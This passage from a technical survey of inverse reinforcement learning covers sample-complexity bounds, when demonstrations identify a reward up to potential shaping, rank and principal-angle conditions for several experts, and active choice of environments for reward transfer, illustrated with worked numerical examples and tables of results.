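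Theorem 4, the finite-sample version, again uses the KL divergence to bound the log-policy error, but its bound is looser than that of Belomestny and colleagues. If every probability is at least p, Theorem 4 multiplies the square root of the divergence by √(2/p), whereas the factor in their inequality is √(log(1/p) + 2). For p = 0.0001, these factors are 141 and 3.3. Both inequalities bound the same quantity, so using the sharper one in Theorem 3 would make the guarantee much less sensitive to rare actions. Theorem 4 also includes a term for Bellman targets that the regression model cannot represent. More data does not reduce this term.

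### An experiment that measures reward error

Most experiments in this field measure how well the learned policy imitates the expert, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the learned reward with the true one. Its simulated environment has continuous states, deterministic transitions and an anchor action whose true reward is zero. The observer's normalisation is therefore correct, and any error comes from estimation.

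The baseline is DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates the anchor action's value using only the transitions in which the expert took that action, whereas GenPQR uses all transitions. Both methods used the same policy estimate, produced by the adversarial method AIRL. The table gives means over 100 simulated datasets, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the squared error.

| Trajectories | Transitions with the anchor action | Mean squared reward error, DeepPQR | Mean squared reward error, GenPQR | Correlation with true reward, DeepPQR | Correlation with true reward, GenPQR |
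|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 ± 0.15 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR has a large advantage over DeepPQR when the anchor action is rare in the data, but only a small one when it is common. A second test held the number of trajectories at 2,500 and raised the number of actions from 5 to 40, which cut the anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. At 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

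The first two rows also show a limit of collecting more data. With five times as many trajectories, GenPQR's squared error fell only to 0.76. If sampling error were the main problem, it should have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier value, or 0.18. Most of the remaining error probably has other sources, such as bias in the AIRL policy estimate or in the neural network that represents Q.

### Linear rewards and the curvature of the loss

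Much faster rates are possible if the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, r_θ(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study this case over a finite horizon, with n independent expert trajectories and a known environment. Their learner minimises

L(θ) = J*(θ) − ⟨θ, φ_E⟩,

where J*(θ) is the best regularised return under r_θ and φ_E is the expert's average feature total per trajectory. Apart from the expert's entropy, which does not depend on θ, L(θ) is the expert's suboptimality under r_θ. How much it reveals about θ depends on the curvature of the loss, which the matrix H of its second derivatives measures.

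In the commuter example with λ = 1 and a single feature, equal to 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road, θ is the reward gap. Then J*(θ) = log(1 + e^θ), and the curvature of the loss is H = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the motorway. The curvature is 0.16 at p = 0.8 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, where even a large change in the gap barely affects the loss.

If Ω were strongly smooth, we would expect from duality that this curvature has a positive minimum. With entropy it has none, because p(1 − p) can be arbitrarily close to zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead prove that L is pseudo-self-concordant, which means that its curvature changes at a limited rate relative to its current size. For the commuter, the derivative of p(1 − p) with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is never larger than p(1 − p) in absolute value. Moving θ by t therefore changes the curvature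 by a factor of at most e^t. If the curvature is 0.16 at the true gap, it is at least about 0.059 for any θ within 1 of that gap.

This local minimum is enough for the proof:

1. Let θ* minimise the loss for the expert's true feature average and θ̂ minimise it for the sample average. The two losses differ only by a linear term, ⟨θ, φ̂ − φ_E⟩.
2. Close to θ*, pseudo-self-concordance ensures that the slope of the loss rises by at least 1 − 1/e = 0.63 times what the curvature at θ* would predict.
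3. At θ̂, the sampling error in the features has to account for this rise. This gives ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_H ≤ 1.58‖φ̂ − φ_E‖_(H⁻¹), where ‖x‖²_H = xᵀHx and H is the curvature at θ*.
4. Sample averages have errors of order 1/√n, so the squared parameter error is of order 1/n.

If the commuter's record shows the motorway on 81 per cent of mornings instead of 80, the recovered reward gap is wrong by 0.064. The error in the Hessian norm is 0.4 × 0.064 = 0.025, which is below the bound of 1.58 × 0.01/0.4 = 0.040.

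The squared error in this norm is about λk/n if the transitions are deterministic and some θ reproduces the expert exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound of the same order, so the rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Random transitions can increase the error because they add noise to the expert's feature totals. If no θ reproduces the expert, the theorem still applies, but θ* is only the best fit in the class. Earlier guarantees either gave a rate of 1/√n for the suboptimality or covered parameter recovery only if the policies visited every state often enough.

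The Hessian norm gives little weight to errors in directions where the loss is nearly flat. To bound the squared parameter error in the ordinary norm, we must divide the squared Hessian-norm error by the smallest curvature in any direction. After a million mornings, the typical error in the gap is 0.0025 for a commuter with p = 0.8 and 0.1 for one with p = 0.9999, although both have the same error in the Hessian norm. The theorem also requires a number of trajectories that grows at least in proportion to the inverse of the smallest curvature. Rare behaviour is therefore still not easy to learn from, even though the theorem doesn't assume uniform coverage.

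More data does not help in directions where the curvature is exactly zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two parameters give the same distribution over trajectories if and only if their difference lies in the kernel of H, the set of directions x with Hx = 0. This set is the same at every θ. For example, a feature that equals 1 for every state and action only adds a constant to the return, so the observer cannot determine its weight. The same is true of any combination of features that amounts to potential shaping. The learner can still estimate the remaining directions at the fast rate. The observer can check whether the features leave any direction undetermined by testing a rank condition.

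### Making the penalty on the reward strongly convex

The strongly convex penalty on the reward in *Beyond Imitation* belongs to a game in which the learner chooses a policy to minimise, and an adversary chooses a reward to maximise,

⟨r, μ_E − μ_π⟩ − H(π) − ψ(r).

Here μ_E and μ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, H(π) is the policy's entropy, and ψ is the penalty, with strong convexity constant m. Let r̂(π) be the adversary's best reward against π, and r* its reward at the equilibrium. The bound we saw earlier, which the paper calls "dual contraction", is then

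‖r̂(π) − r*‖ ≤ (1/m)‖μ_π − μ_E‖.

The norm on the right is the dual of the one on the left. The adversary's optimal reward r̂(π) satisfies ∇ψ(r̂(π)) = μ_E − μ_π, and the assumption of exact matching at equilibrium gives ∇ψ(r*) = 0. The bound follows from applying strong convexity to the difference between these gradients.

A strongly convex function has zero gradient only at its minimum, so under this assumption the choice of penalty determines the limit r* before the observer sees any demonstrations. With the quadratic penalty (m/2)‖r‖², r* is the zero reward described earlier.

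The assumption also conflicts with the rest of the game. An entropy-regularised learner with zero reward chooses every action equally often, so it cannot match a commuter who takes the motorway on 80 per cent of mornings. If each morning is a separate problem, m = 1, and the learner takes the motorway with probability p, then the adversary's best rewards are 0.8 − p for the motorway and p − 0.8 for the back road. The learner's softmax response to these rewards equals p only at the equilibrium, p = 0.599, where the reward gap between the two roads is 0.40.

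This equilibrium contradicts the theorem. If the learner follows the expert's policy, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, but r̂ = 0 differs from r* = (0.20, −0.20). The argument works if the right-hand side uses the equilibrium policy's occupancy measure instead of the expert's. The reward then converges to r* when the learner's policy converges to the equilibrium policy, which differs from the expert's.

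A weaker penalty brings the equilibrium closer to the expert but weakens the bound. With m = 0.01, the learner takes the motorway with probability 0.793 and the reward gap is 1.34, close to the true 1.39, but the factor 1/m is 100. Matching is exact only for penalties whose minimiser already makes the expert's policy optimal, and choosing one requires knowing a compatible reward beforehand.

*Beyond Imitation* uses the dual contraction theorem to support extracting rewards from language models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict demonstrated responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper proves that fine-tuning is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but the proof assumes no additional penalty on the reward, so the theorem does not cover this case. The extracted reward is the log-probability of a token under the fine-tuned model minus its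 log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through training. Errors in this reward therefore depend on ratios of probabilities, as they do for the reward operator. Further training on the extracted reward improved the models. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge, the new LLaMA-3.1-8B responses were preferred to those of the fine-tuned model in 60.6 per cent of comparisons. These comparisons do not measure the error in the reward.

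### Two competing agents

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-step approach to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player's objective is entropy-regularised, so each player's policy is a softmax of each action's average payoff against the opponent's policy. The log-odds of the players' actions then give linear equations for the payoffs. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations for mn payoffs, or 8 equations for 25 unknowns when each has five actions. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are linear in a few known features, and fit the weights by least squares.

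Policy error affects both the log-odds in these equations, as it does with a single agent, and the coefficients, because the average payoff of an action depends on how the opponent plays. Both errors shrink at the same rate. Liao and colleagues prove that the squared error in the payoffs is of order (m² + n²)/N if the equations determine the weights and the observer estimates each policy by counting N plays. The bound requires the policy error to be smaller than the probability of the rarest action.

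If the equations do not determine the weights uniquely, the method returns a set of candidates. The Hausdorff distance between this set and the true set of compatible weights, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other, shrinks as 1/√N. In games with several states and stages, the same distance between sets of rewards shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of observed games, provided that the players reach every state at every stage with at least some fixed positive probability.

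## How more environments or a restricted reward class identify the true reward

Demonstrations from one environment identify the reward at best up to potential shaping, which is enough to predict the expert as long as the transition law and discount factor stay the same. To find the true reward, the observer must either see how an expert with the same reward acts in another environment or know something about the form of the reward.

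### When shaping is harmless and when it is not

Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by a shaping term, v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. This error is harmless in a new environment only if it is a shaping term there too, possibly with a different potential function v.

Suppose a new environment differs from the old one only in where action a leads from state s. The two environments are identical for an agent that never takes a in s. The discounted total of a shaping term is the potential v of the starting state, so v must be the same in both environments. The expected v after taking a in s must therefore be the same too. But this expectation rises if the new environment only moves probability from a state with low v to one with high v, so the condition holds for every such change only if v is constant.

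Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that a reward transfers exactly to every transition law in an open set if and only if the observer knows the reward up to a constant. Transfer to one particular new environment may require less knowledge of the reward.

### A second expert with the same reward

Let two experts share a reward but differ in their transition laws or discount factors. Each policy gives an expression for the same reward, so under entropy regularisation

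λ log π_1(a|s) + v(s) − γ_1 E_1[v(s′)] = λ log π_2(a|s) + w(s) − γ_2 E_2[w(s′)],

where v and w are the value functions of the first and second expert. The observer knows everything here except v and w. There is one linear equation for each state-action pair, and there are 2|S| unknowns.

In the two-state environment, our expert has γ = 0.9 and v = (0, 10). Suppose a second, less patient expert has the same reward but γ = 0.5.

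| State and action | Probability, γ = 0.9 | Probability, γ = 0.5 | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.8 | 0.996 | −0.22 |
| 1, switch | 0.2 | 0.004 | 4.01 |
| 2, stay | 0.5 | 0.014 | 3.55 |
| 2, switch | 0.5 | 0.986 | −0.68 |

The four rows give the equations

0.5w(1) − 0.1v(1) = −0.22

w(1) − 0.5w(2) − v(1) + 0.9v(2) = 4.01

0.5w(2) − 0.1v(2) = 3.55

w(2) − 0.5w(1) − v(2) + 0.9v(1) = −0.68

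Setting v(1) to zero only fixes the constant. The first equation then gives w(1) = −0.44. Adding the second and third gives w(1) + 0.8v(2) = 7.56, so v(2) = 10, which is correct. With one expert, v(2) could have taken any value.

The fourth equation adds no information about the reward, because its left-hand side equals the first equation's plus the third's minus the second's. It does provide a check, because two policies whose log-probabilities violate this relation cannot come from the same reward.

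Cao and colleagues state the general condition. They call a pair of problems value-distinguishing if

v(s) − γ_1 E_1[v(s′)] = w(s) − γ_2 E_2[w(s′)] for every state and action

forces at least one of v and w to be constant. Their Theorem 2 says that for such a pair, the reward consistent with both policies either does not exist or is unique up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues turn this condition into one that a computer can check. Let E be the matrix that copies v(s) to every action in state s (not an expectation here), and let P be the matrix that averages v over the next state. Then (E − γP)v is the shaping term with potential v. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

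rank [E − γ_1P_1, E − γ_2P_2] = 2|S| − 1.

The rank is always less than 2|S|, because constants are shaping terms in every environment. The test determines whether the two environments' spaces of shaping terms share anything besides constants.

Pairs of environments often satisfy the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues drew random transition laws with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 for all 100 random seeds. The condition also held in a 100-cell grid where the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of its chosen one with probability 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. In both settings, they recovered the reward up to a constant from the experts' policies.

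If only the discount factor differs, the condition simplifies. Rearranging the value-distinguishing equation gives

v(s) − w(s) = E[γ_1v(s′) − γ_2w(s′)].

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of γ_1v − γ_2w at the next state must be the same under every action. A second discount factor therefore identifies the reward if and only if constant functions are the only ones with this property. In the two-state environment, staying and switching lead to different states, so a function with this property must have the same value in both. If actions had no effect on the next state, a second discount factor would not help at all.

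### What no number of experts can identify

Suppose a commuter is happier on dry mornings, by the same amount whichever road they take. Choosing a road does not change the weather, so this preference never affects the choice.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable (one that evolves independently of the actions and the other variables, such as the weather). Let f be any function of the weather alone, and in each environment let v(s) be the expected discounted total of f from state s onwards. Then v(s) − γE[v(s′)] = f(s), so f is a shaping term in every environment, even if the weather evolves differently in each.

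For the same reason, the ambiguity is harmless in a new environment where the weather is still exogenous, but it would matter if the commuter could move to a drier city.

Rolland and colleagues give a weaker test for this situation. The rewards that fit two experts also produce the right policy in a third environment exactly when every term that is shaping in both of the first two environments is also shaping in the third. They ran experiments on a grid with 400 states, each combining a cell with the direction of a wind that pushed the agent. The rank never reached the level needed for identification. But after four experts with different wind distributions, adding a fifth ruled out no more rewards, and the recovered reward produced the correct policy under a wind distribution that no expert had faced.

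### Restricting the reward instead

An observer with only one expert can make progress by assuming that the reward has a particular form.

**Rewards that depend only on the state.** If actions have no rewards of their own, the expert prefers one action to another only because of where it leads:

λ(log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)) = γ(E[v(s′)|s, a] − E[v(s′)|s, b]).

Cao and colleagues prove that the expert's policy then identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the only functions v with the same expected next value under every action are constant. This is the condition we just saw for a second discount factor.

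The condition can fail in ordinary environments. For example, suppose a piece on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square every turn, with γ = 0.9, and we add 9 to the reward of every black square and subtract 10 from that of every white one. Starting from a black square, the discounted changes cancel in pairs, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Starting from a white square, they total −10. Neither total depends on how the piece moves, so the policy stays the same even though the reward of every square has changed. If the piece could also stand still, its next square could be either black or white, and the observer could compare the two.

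The assumption that the reward depends only on the state is partly testable. In the two-state environment, the expert stays in state 1 with probability 0.8, so under a state-only reward, state 1 would have to be worth 1.39/0.9 = 1.54 more than state 2. In state 2 the expert is indifferent, so the two states would have to be equally valuable. No state-only reward explains both choices. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which in a sense makes the recovered reward depend on actions as little as possible.

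If the problem ends after a fixed number of steps, the expert's policy changes as the end approaches. When the reward does not change over time, the policy at each step can be treated as that of another expert with the same reward but a different horizon.

Suppose nothing follows the last step, and the expert is indifferent between actions in state 1 on the last step but stays there with probability 0.8 on the step before. The immediate rewards are the same on both steps, so the change in behaviour must come from the value of the next state. Starting the last step in state 1 is therefore worth 1.54 more than starting it in state 2. This difference and the last-step policy in both states together determine the reward up to a constant.

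Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient rank condition for this to work, assuming that the agent can be in any state just before the deadline. When transitions are deterministic, d + 1 steps are enough if the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within d moves. They also give an example where the agent cannot stay in any state, because A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. A horizon of 7 is enough in that case.

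**Linear features.** An observer may know that the reward is a weighted sum of d given features. One expert then identifies the weights if no combination of features is a shaping term, or in symbols if

rank [E − γP, Φ] = |S| + d,

where the columns of Φ are the features. If some combination of features is constant, the highest possible rank is one lower, and the observer recovers the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 grid experiment used a restriction of this kind when it allowed non-zero rewards only in the boundary cells.

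Features can also overcome the problem of exogenous variables. Rolland and colleagues studied a firm that chooses how much to invest, where the state consists of its capital and an exogenous productivity shock. With 400 states and two experts facing shocks of different sizes, the rank was 552, well below the 799 that identification requires. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment. The enlarged matrix had rank 803 = 2 × 400 + 3, so the experts' policies identified the true weights (1, 1 and −1) exactly, with no additive constant left undetermined.

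The rank condition guarantees a unique answer only within the assumed class. If the firm also cared about something outside the three features, no weights would give its true reward, even if they fitted well.

### Why passing the rank test is not enough

The rank test assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that its conclusion can fail badly when the policies are only nearly right. Their example extends the one in the background section, where the expert earns 1 per step in state 1 and the learner infers the negative of this reward. Here γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

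In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25 + β when the agent takes action 0 in state 0, and 0.25 otherwise. The pair passes the rank test for every positive β, so exact policies would identify the reward up to a constant.

Let β = 0.01. As we saw, both rewards lead to random choices in the first environment. In the second, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.498, whereas an agent with the negated reward would take it with probability 0.502. An observer would need about 50,000 visits to state 0 for this difference to reach two standard errors. Measured by the negated reward, the expert's policy in the second environment loses only about 0.0001 of return. For practical purposes, the negated reward therefore fits both experts.

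In a new environment, action 0 in state 0 keeps the agent there, action 1 moves it to state 1, and the agent can never leave state 1. An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 on each step, compared with 0.04 for an agent with the negated reward. Measured by the true reward, the second agent's regularised return from state 0 is 5.85, while the first agent's is 15.48. There is no loss from state 1, where neither action has any effect, so the average loss over the two starting states is 4.81.

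Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report the same figure, but they print a different transition law in their example, in which the agent always leaves state 0 and has a choice only in state 1. That law would give a loss of 1.14, though the argument holds with either law.

The observer sees the expert in two environments, and identifying the reward depends on how the actions' effects differ within each one. In the first environment, the actions all have the same effects, and in the second, their effects differ by β in a single state. One environment sends the agent to state 0 three times as often as the other, but this difference does not matter for identification.

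### Principal angles

Checking for full rank doesn't show when two spaces of shaping terms nearly coincide, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

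The first angle between two spaces of shaping terms is always zero, because both contain the constants. The second, θ_2, is positive exactly when the rank test passes. In the example it is 0.37 degrees for β = 0.01 and 36 degrees for β = 0.75, the largest possible value.

The angle determines how far errors can spread. Suppose that in each of the two environments, the learned reward is within a distance e of the true one after the removal of shaping. The error then lies in two strips of half-width e, one around each space of shaping terms. Two strips that cross at a right angle overlap in a small square. Strips that cross at a narrow angle overlap in a long, thin rhombus, whose farthest corner is at a distance

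e / sin(θ_2/2)

from the centre. This is how far the learned reward can be from the true one, up to a constant. The factor 1/sin(θ_2/2) is 3.3 for β = 0.75 and 313 for β = 0.01.

We can also compute this angle from the matrix in the rank test. If we replace the columns of each block, E − γ_1P_1 and E − γ_2P_2, with an orthonormal basis for their span, the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix is √2 sin(θ_2/2). The smallest is zero because both spans contain the constant vectors. Cao and colleagues had already noted that the stability of the reward depends on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second-smallest in their system of equations. In the example, this ratio is about 1,450 for β = 0.01.

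With two experts, if the estimates of both log-policies converge and the rank test passes, the least-squares solution for v and w converges up to constants. The estimated reward then converges to the true reward, up to a constant, and not merely to a compatible one. But the error in v and w can be as large as λ times the error in the log-policies, divided by the second-smallest singular value.

Theorem 3.10 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour converts this geometry into a guarantee on performance. It assumes steep regularisation and that every policy visits every state often enough. If each of the two experts is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any environment whatsoever, the policy for the learned reward loses at most

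ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ_2/2))

under the true reward. The constants η and σ are those of the earlier two-sided bound on the loss. The proof uses the lower bound in each of the experts' environments to show that the learned reward is close up to shaping. It then applies the rhombus argument, and finally uses the upper bound in the new environment.

The guarantee is very weak at realistic values. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1, a uniform starting state and rewards between −1 and 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula for the entropy regulariser multiplies ε̂ by about 10¹⁸, even before dividing by sin²(θ_2/2). For the Tsallis regulariser with q = ½, the factor is about 2 × 10¹². These are worst cases, and they leave open when better constants are possible.

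A reward learned from a single expert also provably transfers to a new environment if the largest principal angle between the old and new spaces of shaping terms is small, which it is whenever the transition laws are close. However, the bound on the loss includes a term proportional to the squared sine of that angle, which remains even if the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. One expert may therefore be enough to transfer a reward to a nearby environment, but the observer needs two experts in sufficiently different environments to transfer it anywhere.

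The transition laws may themselves be estimates, and sampling error alone can make a deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues show that the true laws pass the rank test if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

ε √(2|A|) max(γ_1, γ_2),

where ε bounds the error in the transition matrix of each action. For β = 0.01, this requires ε to be below about 0.0008.

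Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the second principal angle in a 6-by-6 grid, with one expert in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved its performance in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind and the four actions exchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still found that the method needed many demonstrations, in an experiment with 1,000 to 1,000,000 trajectories per expert.

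### Choosing which environments to observe

Sometimes the observer can decide where the expert acts. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's mass or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues ask which environments to choose from a given set so that the learned reward transfers with as few demonstrations as possible.

They assume entropy regularisation, a finite horizon and a reward that is linear in known features. As we saw for linear rewards, the curvature of the loss shows how much demonstrations reveal about each direction of the parameters. Write H_P for the curvature in environment P, and H_k for the sum of the curvatures over the first k rounds. The information gain of an environment is

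g_k(P) = max over x of (xᵀH_Px) / (xᵀH_kx),

where x ranges over the directions that at least one environment can identify. If the observer has accumulated 50 units of information about one direction and 0.5 about another, an environment that would add 1 unit to the first and 0.25 to the second has a gain of 0.5, entirely because of the second.

The algorithm has two phases:

1. *Warm-up.* Visit the available environments in turn, until the reward estimate is accurate enough for the curvatures computed from it to be reliable.
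2. *Active phase.* In each round, compute the information gain of every environment at the current estimate, request demonstrations in the one with the largest gain, and fit the reward again to all the data.

Information gain is the right criterion because it also limits the loss. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss in environment P is at most g_k(P) times the squared radius of a confidence region for the parameters. The environment with the most information left to gain is therefore also the one where the learned reward may perform worst.

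After n rounds with m trajectories each, the largest loss over the available environments is of order d_*d_U/(nm), apart from logarithms. Here d_U is the number of identifiable directions and d_* measures the noise in the demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the observer kept visiting the environments in turn, the same analysis would replace d_U with the number of environments, which is worse when there are many and most are redundant. An environment outside the set has an additional error from directions that no available environment reveals, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

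The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward, and the required amount of information grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Villin and colleagues therefore set the warm-up to a third of the budget in their experiments. They also tested a variant with no warm-up, which the guarantee does not cover.

The first experiments used sets of 10 random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. In a uniformly diverse set, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two environments, while an arbitrarily diverse set included some pairs that were much more alike than others. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

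| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned policy from one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, using several environments gave most of the benefit, and actively choosing among them added little. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, visiting the environments in turn did hardly better than cloning the expert's policy in one of them, while actively choosing them reduced the loss by about a third. A reward inferred from a single environment generalised worse than the cloned policy in both kinds of set.

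In a second experiment, the agent had to reach one of three goals, and the observer could choose among 100 mazes of 49 cells. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same loss after 20 trajectories as visiting the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with the guarantee caught up with this variant after about 60 trajectories.

The active rule often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. These mazes are informative because if the rest of the maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all the cells it can reach.

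### Learning a reward for one known target

Sometimes the observer has demonstrations from a source environment, such as a test track, and wants a good policy for one particular target environment, such as city streets. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this problem with separate samples of transitions from the two environments. Their only expert acts in the source, so they use an anchor to select one reward from those that fit the demonstrations.

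The obvious modular method first solves the source equation for a function q_1, which determines the anchored reward. It then treats this reward as known when solving for the action values q_2 in the target. Any error in q_1 carries over directly into the reward used in the target.

The alternative is to solve both equations together, as a single problem with a multiplier for each. The multiplier on the target equation measures how much an error in the target's reward affects the final answer. That multiplier feeds into the one on the source equation, so the method weights source errors by their consequences in the target. Hao and colleagues prove that, at the solution, the two terms proportional to a small error Δ in q_1 cancel, so the error affects the objective only through a term in Δ². In the modular method, the term proportional to Δ remains.

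The cancellation does not remove errors from estimating the source's transition law or from the target sample. It makes no difference in a small problem where both methods can solve the estimated source equation exactly, because they find the same q_1. The coupled method should help when the state space is large and an approximation leaves error in the source equation. Hao and colleagues compared the methods in a sepsis treatment simulator, and the results agreed with the theory.

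With unlimited data, both methods converge to the same reward, which is the true one only if the anchor is right.
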